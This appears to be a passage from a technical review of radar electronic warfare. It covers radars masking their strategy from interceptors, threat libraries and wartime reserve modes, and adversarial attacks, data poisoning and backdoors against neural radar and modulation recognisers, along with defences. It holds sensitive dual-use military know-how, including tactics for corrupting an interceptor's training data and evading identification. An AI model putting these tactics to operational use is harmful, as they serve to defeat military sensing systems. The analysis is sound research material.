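They also report that the sum of squares needed about a tenth as much deviation as the sum of square roots. This comparison is hard to interpret because their algorithm assumes a concave utility, one with diminishing returns, and the sum of squares has increasing returns. A radar maximising it puts its whole budget into the component with the lowest probe value. With probes of (1, 2) and (0.5, 2), the best responses are (1, 0) and (2, 0), with utilities of 1 and 4. A concave utility with the same value and slope at the first response could reach at most 3 at the second, so the true utility violates the inequalities before the radar has masked anything.

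In the noisy case, the significance levels were 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and w ranged from 1 to 100,000. Both the error probability P and the radar's loss rose with w and with the significance level. A detector with a lower significance level is more reluctant to call a radar non-adaptive, so the radar had to deviate more to mislead it by the same amount.

The noise simulated for waveform adaptation was very strong, with a standard deviation of 0.55 in each component. If all four probe components were at their average of 1.35, an even response would be 0.185 in each, and more than a third of the interceptor's measurements of it would be negative. The noise in the cost difference between two rounds would have a standard deviation of about 2.1, twice the radar's budget of 1, and the detector bases its threshold on the largest such error among 2,450 comparisons. Without noise, no radar with that budget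 would need a correction larger than 1. The detector could therefore hardly distinguish an adaptive radar from a random one, so misleading it is a modest achievement.

### What the interceptor has to know and control

The interceptor probes the radar with manoeuvres it chooses itself. That assumption is reasonable for a drone sent to test a radar, but less so for a passive listening station, which would have to wait for other aircraft to manoeuvre in useful ways. Each round must also last long enough for the radar's tracking to settle. If that took ten seconds, 50 rounds would take more than eight minutes.

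The interceptor also needs to know the radar's budget. Krishnamurthy derives the linear budget α·β ≤ 1 from a cap on the precision of the Kalman filter, the standard tracking algorithm, which combines predictions of the target's motion with new measurements. In the simplest tracking problem, however, such a cap allows the radar more measurement precision when the target moves more erratically, whereas the linear budget would allow it less. Suppose a target moves along a line in random steps of variance Q, and the cap requires the variance of its predicted position to be at least 2. The radar may then measure with a precision of up to 0.167 when Q is 0.5, and up to 0.5 when Q is 1. Afriat's test also works with nonlinear budgets, but an interceptor using the wrong budget could find contradictions in the choices of a consistent radar.

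The radar's response is harder to measure in the simulated waveform adaptation task than in the simulated beam allocation task. In beam allocation, each drone can measure how strongly the radar illuminates it. In waveform adaptation, the response is the precision achieved in the radar's own receiver. The interceptor would have to estimate this from the waveform, the strength of its own echo and the radar's receiver noise.

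The assumptions also favour the radar. It calculates its masked responses from all 50 probes together, but a real radar has to respond to the first manoeuvre before it sees the second. Pattanayak and colleagues leave this continuous interaction to future work. They suggest a way to mask against methods other than Afriat's test, but it requires the radar to know which method the interceptor uses.

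The most important assumption is that the interceptor doesn't know about the masking, and this assumption remains in the journal version, *Metacognitive Radar* (2023). Pattanayak and colleagues considered modelling the two sides as a game in which one moves first and the other replies, but decided against it because a unique equilibrium might not exist.

An interceptor that suspected masking could explain the middle row of the example in two ways. The radar could have an exponent of 0.3 and be unmasked, or an exponent of 0.5 and be half-masked. The two responses alone can't distinguish these cases, but the interceptor might learn more by watching how the radar tracks an ordinary airliner. A radar that masks only in response to suspected probing would behave differently when tracking the airliner, while one that always masks would lose performance in both situations.

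### Follow-ups, and interceptors that expect masking

The closest later work on radar, *Strategy Concealment using Multi-Radar Data Fusion in Metacognitive Radars* by Bhatia, Rajput and colleagues, simulates three or five radars that pool their budgets through a fusion centre. The centre chooses all their responses together and limits each radar's margin. Over 50 rounds, the radars achieved a higher total utility together than separately, but the gain shrank as masking increased.

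Pooling alone can explain such a gain. Suppose two radars face probes of 0.5 and 2, and each has a budget of 1 and gets utility √β from a response β. Separately they choose responses of 2 and 0.5, with a total utility of 2.12. With a shared budget of 2 they choose 3.2 and 0.2, which raises the total to 2.24. But the first radar now uses 1.6. Bhatia and colleagues assume that the interceptor knows each radar's budget, so it could notice that this radar had exceeded its own. Each radar's response also appears to have only one component. Krishnamurthy excludes that case because any increasing utility would then be consistent with the choices, so the interceptor could not infer the radar's utility and the radar would not need to hide it.

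Bhatia and colleagues assume that the interceptor doesn't know about the fusion centre. If it suspected one, it could check whether several radars are sharing resources as a coordinated group, using an extension of Afriat's test that Krishnamurthy describes. *Multi-Agent Inverse Learning for Sensor Networks* (2025) applies similar reasoning to detect coordination among drones from radar tracking signals.

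Interceptors may also stop relying on Afriat's test. In *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a simulated target uses a neural network to learn the reward of a radar chasing it, and updates its estimate during the chase. The radar doesn't try to hide its reward, so the experiment doesn't show whether masking would work against this kind of learner. Masking may also help radars deal with false targets. *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (2025), a survey, lists switching between strategies in this way as a promising but unexplored defence against them.

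Research outside radar has gone further with deception. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues, 2025) presents methods that lead an observer to infer any wrong reward, a particular wrong reward, or two rewards that explain the agent's behaviour equally well. In simulations, the agents still earned at least 98% of the best possible reward. But *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (2024) identifies weaknesses in earlier methods of hiding a reward, so a method that deceives one observer may not deceive another.

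As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested a radar's masking against an interceptor that expects it. The nearest work is *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026), in which an agent tries to conceal its destination from an observer over many journeys. The observer trains on honest routes, then updates its model after every deceptive one, so the agent has to keep changing how it deceives. A radar that repeatedly met the same interceptor would face a similar problem, but the observer in that study receives feedback after each journey, whereas an interceptor might never find out what the radar was optimising.

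## Threat libraries: unlisted modes and corrupted training data

A radar can also escape recognition by transmitting in a mode that the interceptor has never recorded. Its operators only need to hold that mode in reserve, without using a surrogate network or gradients. The duration of this protection depends on the interceptor's threat library and how quickly its owners can update it. Interceptors that replace the library with a neural network face a further risk because the network learns from signals that the radar's operators chose to transmit.

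### What a library holds

*Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Vedula, Tingstad et al., 2023), a RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force, says that identifying a radar was for decades largely a "memory game". The receiver summarised a signal by a few parameters, such as average frequency, pulse repetition rate and pulse duration, and operators searched printed tables for a match. A computer now compares the signal with a mission data file, which holds each radar's expected parameters and sometimes how the aircraft should respond. Modern warning receivers may record hundreds of parameters, up from a handful in early models.

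The library has to cover more than enemy radars. The Department of the Air Force's *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (2021), the manual that governs American libraries, sorts the data into red for adversaries, grey for other foreign forces, blue for American systems and white for commercial ones. Without the last two groups, a receiver might misidentify a friendly or civilian radar as hostile.

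Each entry in a threat library typically gives the parameter ranges for one mode of one radar. The ranges must allow for measurement error and for any changes the radar makes to its settings within that mode. Wider ranges are more likely to overlap with those of other radars, so the receiver needs a rule for choosing when a signal fits more than one entry.

### Two radars with overlapping ranges

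Suppose a library contains one mode for each of two radars:

| Parameter | Radar A | Radar B |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier frequency (MHz) | 9,300–9,500 | 9,400–9,600 |
| Pulse width (µs) | 0.8–1.2 | 0.8–1.2 |
| PRI (µs) | 900–1,100 | 1,050–1,250 |

The receiver gives each parameter a score of 1 at the centre of its range, falling steadily to 0 at either end, and averages the three scores. It rules out an entry if any parameter lies outside the range. Radar A sends 1 µs pulses at 9,450 MHz, which fit both entries equally well, and its operators change only the PRI:

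| PRI (µs) | Score for A | Score for B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.83 | ruled out | A, correct |
| 1,060 | 0.63 | 0.53 | A, correct |
| 1,090 | 0.53 | 0.63 | B, wrong |
| 1,150 | ruled out | 0.83 | B, wrong |
| 1,300 | ruled out | ruled out | no match |

At 1,090 µs, radar A is still within its own listed range, but the receiver identifies it as radar B. At 1,150 µs, the wrong identification scores as high as the right one did at 1,000 µs. The score measures how well the pulses fit an entry, not the probability that the entry is correct.

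Only the 1,300 µs setting alerts the interceptor. Vedula and colleagues describe how receivers record partial and missing matches for later analysis, so an analyst may well examine that signal. At 1,150 µs, the receiver logs an ordinary sighting of radar B. For lasting protection, an operator should therefore prefer a setting that matches another radar's entry to one that matches nothing, provided the interceptor tends to ignore that radar.

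Both changes reduce the radar's detection range if it looks in each direction for the same length of time as before. A PRI of 1,150 µs gives 13% fewer pulses and reduces the range by 3.4%, while a PRI of 1,300 µs gives 23% fewer pulses and reduces it by 6.3%.

The interceptor could respond by widening radar A's PRI range to 900–1,300 µs. But a genuine radar B on the same frequency would then pass for A at any PRI from 1,050 to 1,133 µs, compared with 1,050 to 1,075 µs under the original ranges. Wider entries cover more unlisted settings but cause more misidentifications of radars that are behaving normally.

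### Modes held back for war

A wartime reserve mode is a way of operating that a radar's owners avoid in peacetime so that no opponent's library contains it. The United States has had official plans for such modes since at least the 1980s. An older version of the U.S. rules, *Air Force Instruction 10-703*, refers to an implementation plan from October 1987 and a Joint Chiefs of Staff policy from July 1990.

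Hardware once limited how much a reserve mode could differ from a radar's usual modes. Vedula and colleagues note that engineers had to swap circuit boards to change the waveform of some early radars, and that the signals carried clear marks of the equipment that produced them. Software-defined radars can generate previously unseen waveforms, though these must still detect targets, and can switch rapidly between them. Their operators therefore do not have to hold a few stored modes in reserve.

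A crew that never transmits in a mode, to keep it secret, cannot practise with it against real aircraft, and engineers may find the mode's faults only in combat. Simulators help with part of this problem.

The best-reported recent encounter took place near Ukraine, where twelve American F-35 fighters from Spangdahlem in Germany collected radar signals between February and May 2022 without crossing the border. In Defense News' *The US Air Force sent F-35s to defend NATO* (2023), the wing's commander, Colonel Craig Andrle, described an SA-20, NATO's name for a version of the Russian S-300 missile system. He knew what it was, and intelligence had placed an SA-20 there, but his aircraft did not identify it. He said it was "potentially" operating in a war reserve mode that the Americans had not seen before. The aircraft flagged the signal, ground staff updated the data and reloaded it, and NATO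 aircraft could then recognise and locate the system.

Andrle said only that the radar was "potentially" in a reserve mode, and an incomplete library entry for an ordinary mode would have produced the same failure. He did not say which parameter had changed, or whether the aircraft reported no match or a wrong one. The episode is still good evidence that a modern receiver can fail to recognise a well-known radar when the signals do not fit the receiver's data. It also shows the limits of a reserve mode, since the crew already knew from other intelligence which radar they were looking at.

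### How long a mode stays unlisted

A reserve mode loses much of its value once an opponent has recorded it and updated the threat library. The Department of the Air Force divides the update process into four steps: detect a change, determine its impact, reprogram the equipment and deliver the update. Analysts or computer models first look for signals that differ from the existing data. Engineers then test how the change affects each receiver. They may decide to rewrite the library, change tactics, replace hardware or do nothing.

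Reprogramming is meant to be fast. Reprogramming centres must set aside all other work to handle emergency changes around the clock, and urgent changes must reach the field within 72 hours. Routine changes wait for the next scheduled update.

Vedula and colleagues asked the people who do the work how long each step takes. Their best case is an emergency update to the library for a single radar or jammer:

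| Step | Best case | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the signal | 24 hours | days to months | years |
| Analyse it | 1 hour or less | 1–4 days | 3 months |
| Assemble intelligence on the emitter | days | 1 month | 6 months |
| Write the library update | within 1 week | 6 months | never, for lack of intelligence |
| Load it onto aircraft | 48 hours | 72 hours | 18 months, or not at all |

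Even in the best cases, the steps before testing take a week or two in total. The experts estimate that a non-routine update for one known threat takes weeks or months. These figures come from interviews, not measurements, and they count from the first interception, whereas the manual's goal for releasing an urgent change counts from its validation. Updates can also skip the early steps if another unit has already collected the signal. Even so, the gap between the manual's goal and the estimates is wide enough to make a reserve mode worth keeping.

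A mission data file can describe only the characteristics its designers provided for. If radar A moves its PRI from 1,000 to 1,300 µs, someone can correct two numbers in the file. If the radar adopts a pattern the file has no field for, programmers have to change the receiver's software, which typically takes nearly two years. Vedula and colleagues found that programmers sometimes avoid this wait by putting stopgap entries in the data file, which can conflict with later software.

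They conclude that updates would have to take seconds to minutes against the most adaptable radars. Automating one step would not achieve this, because the work would pile up at the next manual step.

All of these times depend on somebody noticing the change. In another RAND study, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues compare attacks on military AI with the contest over radar and radio in the Second World War, when the side that recognised a defeated device sooner and replaced it faster had the advantage. They expect a fix for an attacked AI system to take days to weeks to develop and the software to take hours to distribute. The time to detect the attack, however, depends on luck and on how often people check the system's answers. In the two-radar library, the wrong match at 1,150 µs could persist for months because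 nothing prompts an update.

### A neural network in place of the library

A neural classifier can combine many parameters, or raw samples, without anyone specifying ranges. When a radar uses an unlisted mode, a closed-set network still divides its confidence among the known classes, and the shares always add up to 100%, however strange the signal.

Suppose a network trained on the same two radars uses only the PRI and has learned the rule

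P(B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(PRI − 1,075)/25)).

At 1,300 µs, where the library has no match, this network assigns radar B a confidence of 99.99%. Its confidence grows as the signal moves away from the boundary, even where it has no training data. Rejecting low-confidence answers, the simplest way to add an "unknown" option, would therefore not help here.

One remedy is to make confidence depend on distance from known examples. Rabie, Panagamuwa and Kyriakopoulos (2026), in *ELC*, do this for radar pulses with a method from evidence theory. Their network compares the features of a pulse with stored prototypes, which are typical points for the classes. Each prototype provides less support the farther it is from the pulse's features. The network keeps any belief it does not assign to a class as a measure of ignorance.

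In the toy example, let the prototypes lie at 1,000 µs for A and 1,150 µs for B, and let each give its class a support of

s = 0.95 · e^(−(d/50)²),

where d is the distance in microseconds. Combining the two pieces of evidence by the standard rule gives the last column:

| PRI (µs) | Library | Closed-set network | Evidential network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | A | A, 95% | A, 95% |
| 1,075 | tie | 50% each | 82% unassigned |
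| 1,150 | B | B, 95% | B, 95% |
| 1,300 | no match | B, 99.99% | 99.99% unassigned |

The evidential network restores the option of labelling a signal "unknown" when it matches nothing in the library. This protects against new signals but not against imitation. Radar A at 1,150 µs would not be labelled unknown, because its signal coincides with B's prototype.

Rabie and colleagues tested their network on two sets of synthetic radar pulses, each with five classes. When the network left uncertain pulses unclassified, its recall on the rest rose by up to 46% at a signal-to-noise ratio of −20 dB. Such a gain always means classifying fewer pulses. Suppose a network classifies 50 of 100 pulses correctly. If it instead leaves 60 unclassified, 45 of which it would have got wrong, it classifies 35 of the remaining 40 correctly. Its recall rises from 50% to 87.5%, but it correctly identifies 15 fewer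 pulses. The test also used known pulse types in heavy noise, so it does not measure how well the network would flag a reserve mode.

Some studies have tested networks on radars missing from the training data. *Identification of Radar Signals from the Spectrogram with Open-Set Deep Learning*, a 2025 Fraunhofer paper, describes a network that distinguished 50 emitters with 97% accuracy and two techniques that could detect emitters it had not trained on. Xu and colleagues' network for identifying individual radars rejected 87.64% of pulses from unknown radars, but doing so lowered its accuracy on known ones by 5.77 percentage points.

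Those rates would be a problem for an interceptor that rarely receives pulses from unlisted radars. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pulses come from an unlisted radar. The network would reject 88 of them. If its accuracy falls because it rejects pulses it would otherwise have identified, it would also reject at least 571 pulses from known radars, so no more than 13% of its "unknown" reports would be genuine. Combining the results over a whole pulse train would improve this, provided the network did not make the same error on every pulse.

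A familiar radar in an unfamiliar mode differs from an unfamiliar radar because it still has the same amplifier and oscillator. A network that has learned the errors of that hardware might therefore recognise the radar despite the new mode. But those errors can change with frequency and waveform, and there appears to be no published test of the idea on a reserve mode.

Adding a new mode to a network is harder than adding a row to a table, because retraining on new signals can erase what the network learned about old ones. Rabie and colleagues avoid this by giving each new group of classes its own share of the network's weights and freezing the shares already in use. If each group took 20% of the weights, the network would have room for only five groups. The receiver also needs a way to choose which share to apply to a pulse before it has identified the pulse's group.

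A simple change to a signal may even reduce a network's accuracy more than a computed perturbation does. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues did not test electronic intelligence, partly to keep their report unclassified, but they compared the two approaches on a network that recognises speakers by voice. Its accuracy on Mandarin recordings fell from 82% to 70% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, to 56% with added static and to 32% at a lower sampling rate. The comparison is biased towards the simple methods, because the team computed the Carlini–Wagner attack against a transcription network and then used it on the speaker-recognition network. It still suggests that anyone assessing a radar recogniser should try ordinary parameter changes as well as small perturbations added at the time of recognition.

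### Shaping what the interceptor learns

Keeping a mode out of an opponent's records is established practice, but putting misleading material into those records has so far only been proposed for neural recognisers in the public literature. This is possible because interceptors gather much of their reference data in peacetime. *Estimating the Instantaneous Frequency of Linear and Nonlinear Frequency Modulated Radar Signals* (2021) describes how they use intercepted signals to work out what a radar can do and to supply the databases of warning receivers.

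An emitter can move a network's decision boundary by changing the signals in those records, even though it doesn't control the labels. Suppose a simple classifier places the boundary halfway between the average PRIs of radars A and B. If A has always used 1,000 µs and B 1,150 µs, the boundary is 1,075 µs. If A uses only 920 µs in peacetime, the boundary falls to 1,035 µs. In war, A can switch to 1,050 µs and the classifier will label it B, even though every label in the training data was correct.

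This tactic shortens radar A's unambiguous range in peacetime from 150 km to 138 km. Old recordings would also weaken the effect. If 80% of the interceptor's data on radar A came from years when it used 1,000 µs, the boundary would be 1,067 µs and the classifier would still recognise A at 1,050 µs.

A radar's operators might instead use a signal feature that a network can easily learn to rely on, such as the shorter pulses of one radar in Xu and colleagues' data, and drop it when war begins. An analyst can see that a library entry depends on pulse width, but it is much harder to tell which features a network has learned from thousands of recordings. Nobody appears to have published a test of this tactic against a radar recogniser.

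False modes could also enter a conventional library. As a check, the American manual has a reprogramming centre ask intelligence analysts whether a new signal is a true mode of the radar, but the centre starts work without waiting for the reply. An operator who briefly transmitted in a mode he never meant to use again might at least waste his opponent's time. If the false mode resembled another radar's, the new entry would create an overlap like the one between A and B.

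Systems that learn continuously would give an emitter more opportunities to corrupt their training data. In *Cognitive EW*, the American defence contractor HII advertises machine-learning software that keeps improving its classification of radar signals and supports rapid reprogramming close to the fighting, but it gives no test figures. Faster learning shortens the time a reserve mode remains useful, but it may also leave less time to check whether a new signal is genuine.

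### Poisoned labels

Most published poisoning attacks assume more control than a distant emitter has. In a typical backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger to some of the training signals and also changes their labels to a chosen class.

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Modulation Recognition Method via Conceal-Truth-While-Showing-Fake Strategy*, use label poisoning as a defence for communication devices. They want a friendly receiver to recognise the modulation correctly while an eavesdropper with equipment of the same origin gets it wrong. With 40% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded in 89.94% of cases when transmitter and receiver had four antennas each, and in 76.28% when each had one.

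The study concerns communications, and the attack requires the attacker to influence the training labels. An outsider would struggle to corrupt 40% of an interceptor's data unnoticed, but whoever trains the network can poison as much of the data as they like. The closest radar equivalent would be an interceptor that bought or captured a recogniser built by the radar's own side. Otherwise, the attacker would have to break into the interceptor's databases or mislead the people who label the recordings, for example by transmitting one radar's waveform from a site where they expect another.

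*Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026) describes a backdoor whose trigger is distortion from a transmitter's power amplifier. The attacker alters the amplitude of selected symbols in a signal that carries data on many frequencies at once. The amplifier distorts these symbols, and the distortion spreads to neighbouring samples. The attacker trains the network on a mixture of clean and poisoned transmissions, and later sends a signal with the same distortion to make the network misclassify it.

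This is closer to what an emitter could do, because the poison is sent over the air instead of through the interceptor's computers. But the attacker still relabels the poisoned samples, whereas a real emitter would have to leave the labeling to the interceptor. The trigger would also need changing for many radars, because their saturated amplifiers largely remove small variations in amplitude. A pattern in the phase would survive better.

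## Recognisers trained or built to resist attack

An interceptor can defend its network by training it on altered signals or programming it to reject doubtful ones. The best-documented tests of these defences use communication signals, mostly computer-generated. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an equivalent test on radar waveforms. The nearest result, in *Transformers for Robust Radar Waveform Classification*, concerns the choice of network rather than training it against attacks.

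### Training on the worst perturbation

Adversarial training makes an attack part of every training step. An inner search looks for the perturbation that raises the network's loss the most within a size limit, usually by projected gradient descent. An outer step then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed signals. Together they aim to solve

min_θ E[ max_‖δ‖≤ε L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

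where E is the average over the training signals. The search starts afresh at each step, because new weights have new weak points. Training on random pulse loss involves no such search.

In the earlier example of a linear classifier with the score s = 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.7, the inner search finds the same perturbed signal for the searching radar, (0.50, 0.50), which scores −0.2 and is wrongly labelled "track". If the outer step adds 0.2 times this signal to the weights and 0.2 to the constant, the score becomes s = 3.1x₁ − 1.9x₂ − 0.5. The perturbed signal now scores 0.1, so no change of up to 0.1 in each input can alter the searching radar's label. But a tracking radar at (0.48, 0.50), which used to score −0.26, now scores 0.04, and the classifier mislabels it. Adversarial training often lowers accuracy on unaltered signals in this way.

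Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Design method for signal modulation recognition oriented to adversarial robustness*, tried to reduce that loss. They used 18 types of computer-generated shortwave transmission, including Morse code, fax and voice, at signal-to-noise ratios from −10 to 25 dB. They made two changes to ordinary adversarial training. The first creates extra training signals by adding two existing ones in random proportions and weighting their labels to match. The second replaces the usual loss with the hinge loss,

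H = max(0, 1 + highest wrong score − correct score),

which reaches zero only when the correct class leads every other by at least 1. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Attack used in training | Unaltered signals | Single-step attack | 7-step attack | 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.28 | 19.84 | 4.87 | 4.04 |
| Single-step | 84.22 | 51.63 | 10.24 | 8.91 |
| 20-step | 86.48 | 56.29 | 42.27 | 41.99 |
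| 20-step, with both changes | 90.67 | 61.51 | 51.57 | 48.70 |

Zhao and colleagues report an average gain of 7.07%, which is the difference in percentage points between the last two rows, or about 15% in relative terms. Their abstract also gives a 1.61% loss of clean accuracy "compared to traditional adversarial training", but that loss is measured against the undefended network. Compared with traditional adversarial training, clean accuracy rose by 4.19 points.

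The gain depended on combining the two changes. Against the 20-step attack, mixing signals alone raised accuracy only from 41.99% to 43.63%, and the hinge loss alone lowered it to 40.65%.

Even the best network misclassified just over half the signals under the 20-step attack. Zhao and colleagues give a perturbation bound of 0.5 without relating it to the signals' power, so the attack's strength is hard to judge. Training also made similar classes harder to separate. Recognition of unaltered signals fell from 84% to 72% for one kind of radioteletype, and from 91% to 76% for another that differs only in speed. Radar codes such as P1 and P4, which networks already confuse, might also become harder to separate.

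*Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Specific Emitter Identification under Adversarial Attacks* reports the test closest to radar, on aircraft transponders. Adversarial training restored most of the accuracy lost at −32 dB but lowered accuracy on unaltered pulses by 3.03 points, and it barely helped with some transponders. For one of them, it raised accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack only from 21.43% to 28.57%, and lowered accuracy on unaltered pulses from 100% to 85.71%.

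The defence failed once the perturbation exceeded −10 dB. A perturbation at that level reduces a radar's detection range only slightly, so the radar might be able to use one strong enough to overcome the defence.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robust ViT-based Automatic Modulation Recognition in Practical Deep Learning-based Wireless Systems*, tested adversarial training with real transmissions. They recorded more than 30 million samples of 21 communication signal types and scaled each training perturbation to the energy of the background noise. On recorded outdoor signals, this training raised accuracy under attack from 5.31% to 67.51%. When a second transmitter sent perturbations computed against the defended network, accuracy was 20.97% outdoors and about 50% indoors.

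The attack may not explain all of that drop. In separate tests without an attack, Li and colleagues' network scored only 55% to 65% at places, distances or power levels missing from its training data. They do not report how well the defended network classified the new recordings without the perturbation, so the effects of the attack and the new conditions are hard to separate.

### Copying a robust network

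A small receiver may be able to run only a small network, and small networks gain less from adversarial training. Robust distillation trains a large "teacher" network adversarially, then trains a small "student" network to imitate it. *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices* (Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues, 2025) describes a military use much like ELINT, in which opponents perturb their own transmissions and an eavesdropper tries to recognise the modulation.

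Earlier versions of the method train the student to match the teacher's output probabilities. Here both networks are transformers, and the student copies the teacher's attention maps. An attention map is a table of weights that determine how much the network draws on one piece of the signal when it processes another. Each training step begins with a three-step gradient attack on the student. Both networks then process the perturbed signals, and the algorithm adjusts the student's weights to reduce

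L(S(x + δ), y) + Σ‖A_T − A_S‖₂.

The first term is the student's classification loss on the perturbed signals, and the second adds up the differences between the teacher's maps, A_T, and the student's, A_S. The teacher has four layers and the student two, so the algorithm compares each student layer with three of the teacher's.

Zhang and colleagues attacked 1,000 simulated signals of 11 communication types at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB. They state the attack's strength relative to the noise, up to −10 dB, so the strongest perturbation had about a hundredth of the signal's power. Under the iterated attack at that strength, the student was about 63% accurate, compared with 51% for the same small network with ordinary adversarial training and 37% with no defence. The student roughly matched its teacher, which has 3.5 times as many weights. The gains they report are in percentage points.

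In further simulations with fading channels and impulsive noise, distillation beat adversarial training by 19.0 points with one type of fading and 9.6 with another. Li and colleagues found that many samples of two modulations in the main dataset, RML2016.10a, contain only noise or a flat line, even at high signal-to-noise ratios, so accuracies measured on it may not carry over to real signals.

### Rejecting signals that resemble no class

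Neural rejection lets the recogniser decline to classify an altered signal. It uses the same idea as open-set recognition of new radars, but here the unfamiliar signal may come from a known radar. In *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification*, Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025) first train a convolutional network, then feed its last layer of features to a support vector machine. This second classifier scores each class by how close the features are to selected training examples. If the highest score is below a threshold, the system rejects the signal.

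Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and an unaltered signal scores 0.9 for class A and 0.1 for class B. An attack designed only to change the label might stop when the scores reach 0.30 for A and 0.35 for B, and the system would reject the signal. An attacker who knows about the threshold must continue until B's score exceeds 0.5, which usually requires a larger perturbation.

Zhang and colleagues gave their attacker this knowledge. They used 50 signals from RML2016.10a to compute a universal perturbation against the complete system, and tested it on 5,490 others. When the perturbation and the noise each had a tenth of the signal's power, the system's accuracy was almost 20% higher than the undefended network's. This probably means percentage points, though the wording is ambiguous.

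That result may overstate the protection against a radar that alters its own signal. Such a radar can compute a perturbation specifically for its own pulse, whereas a universal perturbation suits a second transmitter that can't predict the signal. The threshold also rejected 10% of the unaltered signals that the system had classified correctly. Any rejection leaves the radar unidentified, which may be enough for its operators.

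*A Hybrid Training-time and Run-time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Modulation Classification* (2024) combines a run-time defence with adversarial training and label smoothing, which trains the network to assign slightly less than full probability to the correct label.

### When the attacker knows about the defence

A defence tested only against old attacks may look much stronger than it is. When Zhao and colleagues trained a network on the single-step attack, its accuracy against that attack rose from 19.84% to 51.63%, but its accuracy against the 20-step attack was only 8.91%. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* likewise warns that a network trained against one attack often remains vulnerable to others.

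A defence can also make an attack fail without making the network robust. Suppose the correct class scores 5 and the best wrong class scores 2. The hinge loss is max(0, 1 + 2 − 5) = 0, and small changes to the input leave it at zero, so an attack that follows its gradient would leave the input unchanged, even if a slightly larger change would fool the network. An attacker who noticed this could instead maximise the wrong class's score minus the correct class's. Zhao and colleagues' undefended network also used the hinge loss and still fell to 4.04%, so their attack evidently did not fail in this way.

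The distillation results pass two checks for such false robustness. The iterated attack caused more errors than the single-step attack, and attacks computed on the student caused more errors than attacks transferred from two other transformers. The student remained about 80% accurate against the transferred attacks, which would probably have worked better if distillation had only hidden the student's gradient.

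Defences that clean the signal before classifying it need the same scrutiny. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, mix clean communication signals with random noise and train a network to recover the originals. The network then processes every received signal before it reaches the classifier. They report accuracy at least 20.58% higher than adversarial training achieves under projected gradient descent attacks, and 10.20% higher on unaltered signals. Both figures are relative, so an increase from 40% to about 48% would count as 20.58%.

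Liu and colleagues define an attack as a perturbation that fools the classifier. An attacker who knew about the denoiser would be a harder test, because they would compute the gradient through both the denoiser and the classifier. Similarly, *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting* limits its conclusion to transmitters that don't know about the eavesdropper's time-frequency defence.

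Keeping a defence secret helps a passive interceptor more than it helps most defenders, because the interceptor sends nothing back that would reveal the defence. The radar's engineers can still read about published defences and train a surrogate recogniser with each one.

*Filtered Randomized Smoothing* (2024) also notes that adversarially trained classifiers are not robust to new, adaptive attacks, and turns to defences with a mathematical guarantee. In randomised smoothing, the interceptor adds random noise to many copies of a signal, classifies each copy and takes a vote. If the winning class has a probability of at least p on a noisy copy, no perturbation with an *l₂* norm below

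R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each value, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

The guarantee holds for any method of attack, but only if the perturbation is weak. For p = 0.99, R is 2.33σ. In a signal of 1,024 I/Q pairs, the noise the interceptor adds has a norm of about 45σ, so the guarantee covers perturbations about 26 dB weaker than that noise. If the noise were 10 dB below the signal, the limit would be about 36 dB below the signal, which a radar could easily exceed.

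### Evidence from outside the network

An interceptor can also compare the network's answer with other evidence. The most useful checks, like the frame-period method, rely on something the emitter can't easily change. Researchers have tested a few such checks on communication signals. An interceptor could reasonably check a radar's identity against its location, track history or other pulse measurements, but there appears to be no published test of how well this exposes an altered radar signal.

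Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning*, tested whether the peak-to-average power ratio, which differs between modulations, can reveal an attack. They compared groups of simulated signals before and after a single-step attack. With 200 signals per group, a statistical test gave a probability of 1.4% or less that so large a difference would arise by chance, for all four modulations. With 50 signals per group, the test missed the attack on the most complex modulation and wrongly found a difference between two groups of unaltered signals with another modulation.

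A radar could pass this check by changing only the phase of its signal, because the amplitude would stay constant. The network-stealth chirps designed by Zhang, Zhu and Li varied in amplitude, so they might well fail it.

Using several receivers helps most when a second transmitter sends the perturbation, because in Kim and colleagues' simulations a perturbation designed for one receiver failed at another. But when a radar perturbs its own pulse, receivers with identical networks may all make the same mistake, so giving them different networks would be a better defence. Researchers could use *BladeSEI*, which contains pulses recorded on four synchronised channels, to test whether small differences between receiver channels also help.

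Two stations can locate a radar by crossing their bearings. A bearing error of 1° shifts the estimate sideways by about 1.7 km at a range of 100 km. That is accurate enough to show within a minute or so that a supposed ground radar is moving at 200 m/s. Location is less useful for telling two candidate radars apart when both are common on similar ships.

Track history can outweigh a single wrong answer from the network. The F-35 crew near Ukraine had outside evidence of this kind. Suppose a site has used radar A for months, and the interceptor puts the odds of A over B at 100 to 1. If the network's evidence favours B by 20 to 1, the combined odds still favour A by 5 to 1. The same calculation would delay recognition of radar B if it had really replaced A.

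The interceptor can also use one recogniser for the waveform inside each pulse and another for the PDWs. If an emitter can fool the first 60% of the time and the second 30%, and the errors are independent, it fools both 18% of the time. Even then, the two recognisers must give the same wrong answer, or their disagreement will raise suspicion. But two recognisers that are each 95% accurate, with independent errors, could disagree on nearly 10% of unaltered signals, so an analyst would have many false alarms to check.
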